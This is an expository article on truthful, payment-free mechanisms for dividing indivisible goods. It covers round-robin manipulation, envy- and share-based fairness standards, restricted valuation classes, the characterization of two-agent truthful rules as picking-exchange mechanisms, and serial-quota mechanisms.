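# Truthful and fair division of indivisible goods when agents' valuations are restricted

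## The problem, the fairness standards and the kinds of valuation

Fair division is the study of how to share resources among people who want different things. Its mathematical literature begins with the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus, who asked in 1948 how to give everyone a proportional share. A cake is easy to share proportionally because it can be cut anywhere. Economists and computer scientists call goods indivisible when each must go whole to one recipient, such as offices in a university building, cabinet seats in a coalition government or work shifts at a museum. Exact equality is often impossible with indivisible goods, as when two people want the only corner office.

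Money would ease this problem, since the winner could compensate the loser. It would also encourage honesty. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the standard design for selling goods to people with private tastes, charges each participant for the loss her presence causes the others, which makes honest bidding her best strategy. Without payments, participants can exaggerate their claims without being charged for it.

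There are n agents and m goods. Agent i has a valuation vᵢ, which assigns every set of goods (a bundle) a number of at least 0. The empty bundle is worth 0, and adding a good never lowers a bundle's value. Most of the literature assumes additive valuations, under which a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. An allocation gives each agent i a bundle Aᵢ, with no good in two bundles. A mechanism, or rule, asks every agent to report a valuation and turns the reports into an allocation. Valuations are private, so nobody can check whether a report is true.

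### Round-robin and the reward for lying

Under round-robin the agents take turns, and each takes the remaining good she likes best, much as captains pick teams in a playground. Suppose two agents share four goods with these values:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Agent 1 moves first. If both pick honestly, agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b, agent 1 takes d (she values c equally) and agent 2 takes c. Agent 1 ends with 11 and agent 2 with 19. But agent 2 values a so little that agent 1 can leave it for her second pick. If she takes b first, agent 2 takes c and agent 1 takes a on her next turn. Agent 1 then ends with 9 + 10 = 19 and agent 2 with 11.

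The trick relies on agent 1 knowing agent 2's preferences. If good a had been agent 2's favourite, agent 1 would have lost her best good by taking b first and ended up with only 10, whereas honest picking would have given her at least 11. Round-robin therefore rewards agents for learning one another's preferences, but a wrong guess can leave an agent worse off than honest picking. Agent 2, who picked honestly throughout, still holds exactly half of her total of 22. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026) point out in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* that when a rule guarantees each agent some minimum share, an honest agent gets it whatever the others report. Honesty is safe in this sense under round-robin, but it does not always give an agent the most value, and when agents pick dishonestly, an allocation that is fair by the reported values may be unfair by the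 true ones.

A rule is truthful if no agent can ever gain by lying. That is, for every agent i, every true valuation vᵢ, every possible lie and every set of reports from the others, the bundle she gets by reporting vᵢ is worth at least as much to her, measured by vᵢ, as the bundle she gets by lying. One truthful rule for the four goods lets agent 1 take any two and gives agent 2 the other two. Agent 1 takes a and b for 19, no report could get her a better pair, and agent 2's report has no effect. The rule's weakness is that if agent 2 had the same values as agent 1, she would get only 2 out of 21.

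Lotteries widen the choice of rules. A rule that uses a lottery is truthful in expectation (TIE) if no lie raises an agent's expected value, whatever the others report. Suppose a rule splits the four goods into two piles and tosses a fair coin to decide who gets which. Agent 1's expected value is (11 + 10)/2 = 10.5 if the piles are {a, d} and {b, c}, and (19 + 2)/2 = 10.5 if they are {a, b} and {c, d}. Under any split, each agent gets each good with probability one half, so the rule can use the reports to choose a balanced split without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

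Bu and Tao (2024), in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, turn this observation into a general two-step method. The first step computes a fractional allocation, a table with the probability that each agent receives each good. The second step finds a lottery over allocations of whole goods that matches these probabilities. With additive valuations, an agent's expected value depends only on the table, so truthfulness in expectation is secured in the first step and the fairness of the final allocation in the second. A property holds ex ante if it holds on average before the draw, and ex post if it holds in every allocation that the lottery can produce.

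The guarantee requires that agents care only about averages. If agent 1 knew how the coin would land, she might well want to steer a and b into her own pile. A stronger notion, universal truthfulness, requires honesty to be best even for an agent who knows the outcome of the draw in advance, which amounts to drawing at random from a list of deterministic truthful rules. A weaker notion, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires honesty to be best only on average over the other agents' values, given a probability distribution for those values. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and Zhang, 2026) studies this notion alongside the usual one.

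### Fairness and efficiency

The main fairness standards are either envy-based or share-based. Envy-based standards compare an agent's bundle with the other agents' bundles, using her own valuation. Share-based standards compare her bundle with a fixed threshold that depends on her valuation and the number of agents. An example with two agents and four goods, which agent 1 values at 10, 9, 1 and 1, is enough to illustrate all of these standards. Agent 2 holds the goods that agent 1 does not.

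An allocation is envy-free if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for all i and j. If agent 1 receives {a, d}, she values her own bundle at 11 and the other bundle at 10, so she feels no envy. When two agents both value a single good, no allocation is envy-free unless the good is left unallocated, so researchers use relaxations of envy-freeness.

Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) allows an agent to envy another's bundle only if removing some single good from that bundle would end the envy. If agent 1 holds only b, agent 1 values that bundle at 9 and the other at 12. Removing a from the other bundle leaves a value of 2, so EF1 holds. Round-robin always satisfies EF1 on the reported values. When agent 1 picks first, agent 2 values each good she picks at least as much as the good agent 1 picks next, so she does not envy agent 1's bundle once agent 1's first pick is removed.

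Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) is stricter, since the envy must disappear whichever good is removed from the other bundle. The bundle {b} fails EFX because the other bundle is still worth 11 to agent 1 after c is removed. The bundle {a} satisfies EFX because agent 1 values it at 10, and removing any one good from the other bundle lowers its value from 11 to 10 or less. EF1 allocations always exist. With additive valuations, EFX allocations were known to exist for up to three agents, but the question was still open for four or more when Bu and Tao wrote in 2024.

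EF(+u, −v) requires envy to vanish after adding at most u goods to one's own bundle and removing at most v from the other's. EF1 is the case EF(+0, −1), and larger u and v make the condition looser. Suppose agent 1 holds only c, so she values her own bundle at 1 and the other at 20. Removing a from the other bundle leaves 10, so EF1 fails. If she may also add a to her own bundle, she compares 11 with 10, and EF(+1, −1) holds. The added good may be the one removed from the other bundle, as here, which makes EF(+1, −1) weaker than it may appear.

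An agent's proportional share is 1/n of her value for all the goods, here 21/2 = 10.5. Proportionality up to one good (PROP1) requires that she would reach this share if she were given some one good that she did not get. If agent 1 gets only c, adding a good worth 10 brings her to 11, so PROP1 holds for her even though c is worth only 1/21 of the total. If she gets nothing, adding one good brings her to at most 10, so PROP1 fails.

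The maximin share (MMS), which the economist Eric Budish proposed in 2011, is the most an agent can secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one. Agent 1's best division is {a, d} and {b, c}, worth 11 and 10 to her, so her MMS is 10. An allocation is α-MMS if every agent gets at least a fraction α of her own MMS. The bundle {b}, worth 9, gives agent 1 nine tenths of hers. Two agents can always both get their full MMS, for example when one cuts and the other chooses. With three or more agents, some instances have no allocation that gives everyone their full MMS. The best fraction proved for every number of agents is 7/9, and the achievable fraction approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, according to the survey in Babaioff and Frosh (2026), *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*. All these figures assume that the allocator knows the true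 values.

One very valuable good inflates the proportional share. If a were worth 100 to agent 1, her proportional share would rise to 55.5, and any bundle without a would be worth far less than that. The truncated proportional share (TPS) corrects for this. It is the smaller of the proportional share and the TPS that remains after removing the best good and one agent; for a single agent, it is the value of everything left. With a at 100, the TPS is min(55.5, 11) = 11, the same as if a's value were capped at 11. With the original values, it is min(10.5, 11) = 10.5. Babaioff and colleagues record the order MMS ≤ TPS ≤ proportional share, so a guarantee on the TPS also holds for the MMS. The TPS is also quick to compute, while finding the MMS is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

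None of these standards rules out waste. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In the honest round-robin above, agent 1 could have taken c instead of d and still had goods worth 11, leaving agent 2 with b and d, worth 12. That allocation would not be Pareto-optimal, because swapping c and d keeps agent 1 at 11 and raises agent 2 to 19. For lotteries, ex-ante Pareto-optimality is a stronger requirement than ex-post Pareto-optimality. Suppose one agent values two goods at 3 and 1, the other values them at 1 and 3, and a coin toss decides who gets both. Either outcome is Pareto-optimal, since the loser can gain only at the winner's expense. But the lottery is not Pareto-optimal ex ante, because each agent's expected value is 2, and giving each her favourite good would guarantee her 3.

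These standards are hard to combine with truthfulness. Even for two agents with additive valuations, no deterministic truthful rule that allocates every good can guarantee EF(+u, −v) for any fixed u and v.

### Which valuations contain which

The usual way out is to assume something about what people want. Researchers have tried many assumptions, and they nest only partly.

| Class | Condition | Example with goods a, b, c | Contained in |
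|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | An extra good never lowers the value | a and b worth 0 alone and 10 together, like two shoes | (widest class) |
| Submodular | An extra good adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it | a and b worth 5 each, 7 together | Monotone |
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its goods | 10, 9, 1 | Submodular |
| Bounded range | Additive; values (or all values above 0) lie between two fixed bounds | 1, 1.05, 1.1 | Additive |
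| Bi-valued | Additive; every good is worth p or q, the same two numbers for all agents | 5, 5, 2 | Bounded range |
| Binary additive | Additive; every good is worth 0 or 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Bi-valued and matroid-rank |
| Matroid-rank | Submodular; every extra good adds 0 or 1 | a and b worth 1 each and 1 together; c adds 1 | Submodular |
| Leveled | Any larger bundle beats any smaller one | 10, 9, 8 | Monotone |
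| Lexicographic | The best good decides, then the second best, and so on | 4, 2, 1 | Additive, as a ranking of bundles |

*Fair and Truthful Allocations Under Leveled Valuations* (Christodoulou and Christoforidis, 2024) places two more classes between submodular and monotone valuations. A fractionally subadditive (XOS) valuation is the maximum of several additive ones. For example, a person might value a set of tools by the one job it serves best. Under a subadditive valuation, two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

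A matroid-rank valuation gives each bundle the size of the largest feasible set inside it, where the feasible sets form a matroid. This means that every subset of a feasible set is feasible and that, given two feasible sets of different sizes, some element of the larger can be added to the smaller to form another feasible set. The only additive matroid-rank valuations are the binary additive ones. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2020) gives the example of art students who work as museum guides. A student wants as many shifts as possible and does not care which. If she can take any shifts except those that clash with her classes, her valuation is binary additive. If the museum also forbids two shifts on one day, a second Monday shift adds nothing once she has the first, so her valuation is still matroid-rank but no longer additive.

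The second property can fail naturally. Suppose a student can work either one long shift a or any of the short shifts b, c and d. Adding c to a gains her nothing, but adding c to a and b gains her 1, because she can drop a and work b and c. Each extra shift still adds 0 or 1, but the valuation is XOS and not submodular.

With leveled preferences, an agent prefers any larger bundle to any smaller one, and quality matters only between bundles of the same size. With lexicographic preferences, the best good outweighs all the others combined, as it does with values 8, 4, 2 and 1, where 8 exceeds 4 + 2 + 1. No preference over three or more goods can be both. Leveled valuations need not be additive or even subadditive, but an additive valuation is leveled if every good is worth between 1 and 1 + ε, with ε smaller than 1/m, because any k + 1 goods are then worth more than any k. Babaioff, Ezra and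 Feige use the similar term "ε-leveled" for additive valuations in which each good is worth either 0 or between 1 and 1 + ε.

A smaller class of valuations makes the designer's task easier for two reasons. First, there are fewer lies to guard against. With four goods and binary additive valuations, an agent has 16 possible reports and so 15 possible lies, and agent 1's trick of ranking b just above a is not among them. Second, the rule has to be fair on fewer profiles (combinations of valuations, one for each agent). The rule that gave agent 1 two of the four goods treats agent 2 badly if both agents want only a and b. With leveled valuations that profile cannot occur, and giving each agent two goods is a reasonable division.

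Restricting valuations can allow new truthful rules and can reduce the number of profiles on which a rule must be fair, but these gains need not come together. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (Babaioff and Manaker Morag, 2024) shows that, under two side conditions on the rule, narrowing all strict monotone preferences to lexicographic ones adds no new truthful rules. Any improvement in fairness there has to come from having fewer profiles. For binary additive valuations, the restriction does allow new truthful rules, and *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2020) gives a deterministic rule that is truthful, EF1 and Pareto-optimal.

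A rule that is truthful and fair on one class of valuations remains so on every smaller class inside it, and an impossibility for a class holds for every larger class that contains it. Results do not automatically carry over between classes that only overlap, such as leveled and additive valuations. All of this assumes that the agents' tastes really belong to the class. For example, agent 1 may want both a and b but like a slightly better. If she can only mark each good as wanted or unwanted, a rule that is truthful for binary tastes may give her a small incentive to misreport.

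### Goods that nobody receives

Papers differ on whether a rule must allocate every good. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2018), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, require it, as do Bu and Tao and, in their work on leveled valuations, Christodoulou and Christoforidis. Babaioff and Manaker Morag allow a rule to discard goods, as do Babaioff and Frosh. Allowing this gives a designer more options, so an impossibility result is stronger if it also covers rules that discard goods, while a positive result is stronger if its rule allocates all of them.

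When a rule may discard goods, envy-based standards can impose almost no constraint. A rule that throws everything away is truthful and envy-free. But it gives agent 1 nothing, although her maximin share is 10, so share-based standards still constrain rules in this setting. Some researchers deliberately allow a little waste to get honest reports, a practice called money burning.

The convention also means that an impossibility result for two agents who must receive all the goods does not directly imply one for three agents. Babaioff and Manaker Morag explain that the third agent can take goods that would otherwise spoil the balance between the first two.

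Goods that neither agent wants can affect whether an allocation satisfies EFX. Suppose two agents with binary additive valuations want the same three goods out of a larger set, and one gets two of the three while the other gets one. If the first agent's bundle also contains an unwanted good, EFX fails, because removing that good leaves two wanted goods against one. So if every good must be allocated, the agent with one wanted good has to take all the unwanted ones. Babaioff and colleagues used this constraint in their 2020 paper to prove that no deterministic truthful rule for two agents with binary additive valuations can allocate every good, maximise total value and satisfy EFX. Their own rule meets the other requirements by leaving unwanted goods unallocated.

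## Two agents with additive valuations: what every deterministic truthful rule looks like

In 2017, Amanatidis and colleagues characterized the deterministic truthful rules for two agents with additive valuations. Their theorem covers every rule that allocates all the goods and lets agents report any positive value for each good. The only earlier characterization they knew of, by Caragiannis and co-authors in 2009, dealt with just two goods. Other work had either added a requirement such as Pareto-optimality, which leaves little beyond dictatorships, or allowed arbitrary valuations, which also leaves very few rules. With additive valuations there are many more, and all of them combine menus and swaps.

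### Menus

A picking mechanism divides the goods into two parts, N₁ and N₂, before the agents report their valuations. Each part has a menu, a fixed list of bundles (offers) of goods from that part. Agent 1 receives the offer she values most from the menu for N₁, and agent 2 gets the rest of N₁. The roles are reversed on N₂. Each good must appear in at least one offer on its part's menu but not in all of them, because otherwise it would always go to the same agent.

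The paper's example has six goods. Agent 1's menu on {a, b, c, d} consists of {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, and agent 2's menu on {e, f} consists of {e} and {f}.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Agent 1 values her offers at 8, 10 and 10. The rule breaks ties by a fixed order in which {b, c} comes before {d}, so she receives b and c, and agent 2 receives a and d. Agent 2 then takes e, which leaves f for agent 1. Agent 1 ends with 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 and agent 2 with 2 + 1 + 5 = 8.

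Neither agent can gain by lying, because each agent's report affects only the choice from her own menu, and an honest report gets her the best offer there. But the outcome is wasteful, because agent 1 values agent 2's bundle at 17 and agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at 12, so both would be better off swapping bundles. The rule cannot add that swap at the end, because an agent might then pick a bundle she does not want in order to trade it away.

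It matters that neither agent's report can change the other's menu. In cut-and-choose, agent 1 divides the goods into two piles and agent 2 picks one, so agent 1's report sets agent 2's menu. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016) note in *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations* that if agent 1 knows agent 2's values, she can choose the division that leaves her with the most value. Round-robin has the same flaw, since the goods still available on an agent's second turn depend on what the other agent took.

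The rule must also break ties carefully. In the example, agent 1 is indifferent between {b, c} and {d}. If agent 1 takes {d}, agent 2 gets a, b and c, worth 11 to her, but if agent 1 takes {b, c}, she gets only a and d, worth 3. If the rule broke such ties to leave agent 2 as little as possible according to her own report, she could claim that d is worth 100 and receive a, b and c. Breaking ties by a fixed order or in agent 2's favour avoids this.

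### Swaps

An exchange mechanism initially assigns a set of goods E₁ to agent 1 and the remaining goods, E₂, to agent 2. It also has a fixed list of possible deals, each of which swaps some goods from E₁ for some from E₂. Based on the agents' reports, the mechanism carries out a deal if both would gain and never carries it out if either would lose. If neither would lose but at least one is indifferent, the tie-breaking rule decides.

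In the paper's example, agent 1 starts with a, b and c, agent 2 starts with d and e, and the only possible deal swaps b and c for d.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Agent 1 gives up 5 and gains 7, while agent 2 gives up 4 and gains 7, so the swap takes place. Agent 1's value rises from 11 to 13 and agent 2's from 11 to 14. An agent who lied could only block a deal she wants or consent to one she does not want.

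No good may appear in two deals. Suppose that in this example the rule also listed a smaller deal, b alone for d. Both agents would gain from either deal, but agent 1 would rather keep c and agent 2 would rather have it. If the rule favoured the larger deal, agent 1 could claim that c is worth 10 to her, so that the larger deal looks like a loss and only the smaller one remains. If the rule favoured the smaller deal, agent 2 could claim to value b at 3 and c at 2, so that b alone seems too little for d and only the larger deal remains.

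A picking-exchange mechanism splits the goods into four sets, N₁, N₂, E₁ and E₂, and uses menus on the first two and swaps on the others. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that every deterministic truthful rule that hands out all goods to two additive agents is a picking-exchange mechanism. Conversely, every picking-exchange mechanism with sensible tie-breaking is truthful. Halpern and colleagues, for instance, use the theorem to bound the total value that truthful rules can reach on random instances.

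Further requirements quickly narrow this family of rules. Suppose the rule must treat the goods alike, so that renaming the goods only renames the outcome. Then, leaving ties aside, either one agent always gets everything, or one agent picks a fixed number of goods and the other gets the rest, which is the two-agent case of a serial-quota mechanism. If the rule must instead be Pareto-optimal, it can take at most three forms. Either one agent gets everything, or one agent picks all the goods but one, or one agent owns a single good, the other owns the rest, and the only trade allowed is to swap the two holdings. In all three forms, one agent ends up with at most one good.

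### Control

The proof depends on which agent can guarantee herself a given good. An agent strongly desires a set S if she values each good in S more than all the goods outside S combined. If she values goods a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 1 and 1, she strongly desires {a, b}, since 10 and 9 each exceed 1 + 1, but not {a}, since 10 is less than 9 + 1 + 1. An agent controls S under a given rule if she receives all of S whenever she strongly desires it, whatever the other agent reports.

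The Control Lemma starts from a single profile. Suppose both agents strongly desire S and the rule gives all of it to agent 1. Then agent 1 controls S and every subset of S. The argument changes one report at a time:

- Replace agent 2's report with any other. If the new report got her even one good from S, she would have had a reason to lie in the original profile, where she got nothing from S and valued each of its goods above everything else combined. So agent 1 still receives all of S.
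- Now replace agent 1's report with any other that strongly desires S. If she lost a good from S, an agent who truly held the new values would do better to send the old report, which secures the whole set. So agent 1 receives S in every profile in which she strongly desires it.
- Finally, let agent 1 strongly desire only a smaller set T inside S. If she failed to get all of T, she could pretend to desire S strongly and receive S, which contains T.

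For a single good g, the lemma applies without assuming who wins. In a profile where both agents strongly desire g, the rule has to give g to one of them, and that agent controls g. So under a truthful rule, exactly one agent controls each good. In the six-good example, agent 1 controls a, b, c and d individually, as well as the pairs {a, b} and {b, c}. She does not control {a, c}, because no offer contains both goods.

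The sets each agent controls also determine the menus and endowments of an unknown truthful rule. Every good appears in the maximal controlled sets of exactly one agent. The goods common to all of agent 1's maximal sets form E₁, since she can get them whichever set she chooses. Her other goods form N₁, and each maximal set, with E₁ removed, is an offer on her menu. In the six-good example, her maximal sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, which have no good in common, so E₁ is empty and the three sets are the menu. In the five-good example, her only maximal set is {a, b, c}, which is her whole endowment.

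The long part of the proof shows that the rule behaves like the mechanism with these parts. Each step is by contradiction. If the rule departed from the mechanism, one could build a chain of profiles in which some agent would gain by lying. On N₁, agent 1 never receives a set of goods that no single offer contains, because she could use it to gain control of a larger set than she actually controls. She also never receives less than her best offer. She could have insisted on that offer, so if she received less, she must have given up part of it in return for goods the other agent controls, and such a trade leads to profiles in which both agents are entitled to the same good.

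For the endowments, the proof starts with the smallest sets that can ever change hands. Each can be exchanged for exactly one set on the other side, and different pairs never overlap, for the reason illustrated by the two competing deals. Every larger exchange is a combination of these pairs, and if neither agent is indifferent, a pair changes hands exactly when both gain. The menus and the exchanges are independent when no two bundles have the same value, but the last step is needed because a rule may settle a tie on a menu and a tie over an exchange together.

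### One controlled good is tolerable, two are not

Control of single goods rules out any guarantee close to envy-freeness or proportionality. Suppose agent 1 controls one of four goods, a. Agent 1 values a at 4, agent 2 values it at 1000, and both value each of the other goods at 1. Agent 1 strongly desires a and therefore gets it, so agent 2 has at most 3 and envies agent 1 by at least 997. If agent 2 had a and agent 1 had the rest, only agent 1 would be envious, by 1. Replacing 1000 with a larger number makes agent 2's envy arbitrarily large, while the envy in the other allocation stays at 1.

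The relaxed standards permit this. EF1 disregards one good in the other agent's bundle, and agent 2's maximin share is only 3 here because only one of her two piles can contain a. They rule out control of a pair, however. Suppose agent 1 controls {a, b} and values the goods at 4, 4, 1 and 1, while agent 2 values them at 1000, 1000, 1 and 1. Agent 1 takes both a and b, leaving agent 2 with at most 2. After disregarding one of agent 1's goods, agent 2 still values the other at 1000, and her maximin share is 1001. A truthful rule that guarantees EF1, or any fixed fraction of the maximin share, must therefore never give either agent control of two goods.

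Very few picking-exchange mechanisms pass this test. An offer with two goods, an endowment of two goods, or an endowment of one good next to a menu would each give control of a pair. With three or more goods, the remaining mechanisms have no swaps and split the goods into two parts, one of which may be empty. Each agent receives her favourite good from her own part, and the other agent gets the rest of that part.

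With at most three goods, all of these rules satisfy EF1. With four goods, EF1 requires two parts of two goods each. Every agent then ends up with two goods, at least one of which is among her top two, so once she disregards the better good in the other bundle, the one left over is no better than her best. With five or more goods no truthful rule satisfies EF1. However the rule splits five goods, one part has at least three, say a, b and c, with d and e in the other:

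| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

Agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes d, and each agent receives the goods the other left behind. Agent 1 then holds a and e, worth 12 to her, while agent 2 holds b, c and d, worth 30 to agent 1. Removing one good from agent 2's bundle still leaves goods worth 20 to agent 1, more than the 12 she holds.

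### The best guarantee on the maximin share

Under the rule that does best on the maximin share, agent 1 takes her favourite good and agent 2 gets everything else. Amanatidis and colleagues had proposed it in the 2016 paper. Agent 2 always reaches her full maximin share, because she misses only one good and so holds all of at least one pile in her best division. Agent 1 may fall well short. When she divides m goods into two piles, the smaller pile has at most ⌊m/2⌋ goods (m/2 rounded down), none worth more than her favourite. Her maximin share is thus at most ⌊m/2⌋ times what she receives, so the rule guarantees her a fraction 1/⌊m/2⌋ of it. If she values all goods equally, she gets exactly that fraction, which is the whole share with two or three goods, half with four or five, and a fiftieth with a hundred.

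No deterministic truthful rule that hands out all goods does better. Suppose six goods form two parts, {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}. Agent 1 values a slightly above 1, b and c at 1, d at 3, and e and f at almost nothing. Agent 2 values d slightly above 1, e and f at 1, a at 3, and b and c at almost nothing. Agent 1 takes a and agent 2 takes d, so each gets goods she values at little more than 1 in total. But agent 1's maximin share is 3, because she could put d in one pile and a, b and c in the other. In general, an agent whose part has k goods may get only about 1/k of her share, and one of the two parts has at least half of the goods. Even the worst rules of this type guarantee each agent 1/(m − 1) of her share.

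The 2016 paper had proved that no truthful rule can guarantee more than half of the maximin share when there are four or more goods. The proof assumed a rule with a better guarantee and applied it to a series of hand-made profiles until no possible allocation remained. This left open whether a truthful rule could guarantee some constant fraction for any number of goods, a question the characterization settled.

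It also answered another of their questions, whether a truthful rule could use the actual numbers that agents report. With two agents, no truthful rule that guarantees any fraction at all can do so. Apart from odd ways of breaking ties, the rules that do guarantee a fraction depend only on each agent's favourite good in her part.

Much of the loss comes from the agents' freedom to lie about their rankings. In 2016, Amanatidis and colleagues also studied the case where the allocator already knows how each agent ranks the goods and asks only for the values. Any fixed picking order is then truthful, because the allocator can pick for the agents. If agent 1 gets one pick, agent 2 gets the next two, and this pattern repeats, both are guaranteed two thirds of their maximin share. With four goods, a truthful rule can guarantee both agents their full share. If they have different favourites, the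 picking order is 1, 2, 2, 1. If they have the same favourite, agent 1 chooses between that good alone and her second and third goods together, and agent 2 gets the rest. With six or more goods, no truthful rule can guarantee more than four fifths, even when the rankings are known.

### Looser limits on envy

EF(+u, −v) allows an agent to control more than one good, but Bu and Tao first show that no agent may control more than u + v. Suppose agent 1 controls u + v + 1 goods, and both agents value each of these at m and every other good at 1. Agent 1 then receives all the goods worth m. After agent 2 removes v of them from agent 1's bundle and adds u of them to her own, agent 1's bundle still has u + 1 of them and hers has only u. Her other goods, worth 1 each and fewer than m in number, do not make up the difference.

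This keeps the offers small while the number of goods grows. Agent 1 controls whatever she chooses from her menu together with her endowment, so an offer has at most u + v goods. Now let her value all goods in N₁ equally and all other goods at almost nothing. If N₁ has more than 3(u + v) goods, she gets at most u + v of them and agent 2 gets more than 2(u + v). The difference exceeds u + v, so adding u goods and removing v cannot close it. N₁ can therefore have at most 3(u + v) goods, and the same limit holds for N₂. Endowments do not help, since every good in them counts toward the u + v goods an agent may control.

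Bu and Tao conclude that the guarantee fails whenever m is at least 6u + 6v + 2, which is 122 goods for u = v = 10. The threshold is not sharp: for EF1 it is eight goods, although EF1 already can't be guaranteed with five. Because a threshold exists for every u and v, no fixed allowance of added and removed goods is large enough for all instances.

### Chores

The results carry over to two agents dividing chores, tasks that each wants to avoid. In *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) run a rule for goods on the agents' costs, treating them as values, and then swap the two bundles. Because of the swap, an agent minimizes their own cost by maximizing the "value" the goods rule would give them, so the new rule is truthful exactly when the old one is. As with goods, a deterministic truthful rule can guarantee EF1 for up to four items but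 not for five or more.

For chores, the favourite-good rule becomes one in which agent 1 passes her most hated chore to agent 2 and does all the others. An agent's maximin share is now the cost of the worse pile in the most even division. With m ≥ 2 chores, this rule keeps each agent's cost within 2 − 1/⌊m/2⌋ times her maximin share, and no truthful rule does better. An agent who did every chore would bear at most twice her maximin share, so with many chores truthful rules barely improve on giving all the work to one person, even though the bound looks milder than the one for goods.

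### Where the proof uses its assumptions

Agents may report any positive numbers. The Control Lemma depends on extreme reports, in which an agent strongly desires one good, meaning that she values it more than all the others together. The rule must allow for such reports because an agent might really have those values. If every good had to be worth between 1 and 1.1, then with three or more goods no agent could strongly desire a single good, and the proof step that gives each good a controller would not apply. Letting agents report zeros as well only enlarges the class of valuations, so the impossibility results still hold.

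The rule must also allocate every good, so when both agents strongly desire g, one of them must receive it. If the rule may discard goods, it can withhold g from both, and the lemma then does not show that either agent controls g.

Finally, the rule uses no lottery. When a coin toss decides who gets which of two piles, as in the earlier example, neither agent can guarantee getting a particular good. Bu and Tao show how to choose the piles so that both outcomes satisfy EF1, for any number of goods.

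## Many agents with additive valuations: choosing in turn with fixed quotas

One of the truthful rules for two agents lets the first take a fixed number of goods and leaves the rest to the second. A serial-quota mechanism extends this rule to any number of agents. The designer fixes an order of the agents and a quota for each, with the quotas adding up to at most m. On her turn, each agent takes her favourite bundle of her quota's size from the remaining goods, which under an additive valuation consists of the goods she values most. If the quotas add up to less than m, some goods go to nobody.

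The mechanism is truthful because the goods left when an agent's turn comes depend only on the reports of the agents before her, and her quota depends on no report. Her own report therefore only determines which bundle of that size she gets from those goods, and she gets the best one by reporting honestly.

Serial-quota mechanisms are also non-bossy and neutral. A rule is non-bossy if no agent can change the others' bundles without changing her own, and neutral if renaming the goods in every report only renames them in the outcome. Truthfulness implies neither property. Suppose agent 1 gets nothing, agent 2 gets whichever good agent 1 ranks first, and agent 3 gets all the others. Agent 1 cannot affect her own bundle, and the other agents' reports have no effect, so the rule is truthful. It is also neutral, but it is bossy. A rule that ignores the reports and always makes the same allocation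 is truthful and non-bossy, but not neutral.

### Characterizations that require Pareto-optimality

Early characterizations also required the rule to be Pareto-optimal, which excludes most quotas. Suppose agent 1 picks one of three goods and agent 2 gets the other two. Agent 1 values the goods at 11, 10 and 10, and agent 2 values them at 10, 1 and 1. Agent 1 picks the first good, so she gets a value of 11 and agent 2 gets 2. Swapping bundles would give them 20 and 10, so the allocation is not Pareto-optimal.

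No such trade exists if every agent after the first has at most one good and all the goods are allocated. Each later agent who holds a good must still hold one after the trade, so agent 1 cannot end with more goods than she has, and she already holds the best bundle of that size. Pápai (2000), in *Strategyproof multiple assignment using quotas*, proved that when agents may have any strict monotone preferences, these are the only rules that are truthful, non-bossy, neutral and Pareto-optimal. Strict means that an agent is never indifferent between two different bundles. If preferences are instead leveled, nobody will give up quantity for quality, so every serial-quota mechanism that allocates all the goods is Pareto-optimal.

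Pápai (2001), in *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments*, allowed agents to dislike some goods and replaced Pareto-optimality with citizen sovereignty, the requirement that every allocation results from some set of reports. The only strategyproof and nonbossy rules that meet this requirement are sequential dictatorships. The first agent takes her favourite bundle, the next takes her favourite from what is left, and earlier choices may determine who comes next. If all goods are desirable, the first agent takes everything. Pápai found in the working-paper version, *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments* (2001), that only bossy rules can avoid this outcome. That version assumes Pareto-optimality instead of citizen sovereignty.

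Two later papers, by Bettina Klaus and Eiichi Miyagawa (2002) and by Lars Ehlers and Klaus (2003), add further conditions, including, in the second paper, that no group of agents can gain by lying together. Amanatidis and colleagues list both among the results that require truthfulness and Pareto-optimality and find that only some type of dictatorship is possible. They add that most of this literature assumes strict preferences over all bundles.

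Halpern and colleagues credit James Schummer (1996) with the result that, for additive preferences, a serial dictatorship is the only truthful and Pareto-optimal rule. This is not strictly true for two agents, because two of the three forms such a rule can take are not dictatorships, but those two are hardly fairer.

Other authors study rules that fix in advance how many goods each agent receives. Lars-Gunnar Svensson (1999) studied the case where each agent receives one good, such as a house. John Hatfield (2009) studied the case where every agent receives the same number of goods, and Hadi Hosseini and Kate Larson (2019) allowed other fixed quotas.

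| Characterization | Preferences | Requirements besides truthfulness | Remaining rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pápai (2000) | Strict and monotone | Non-bossy, neutral, Pareto-optimal | Serial quotas, at most one good for each agent after the first |
| Pápai (2000) | Strict and leveled | Non-bossy, neutral, Pareto-optimal | Serial quotas that use up all the goods |
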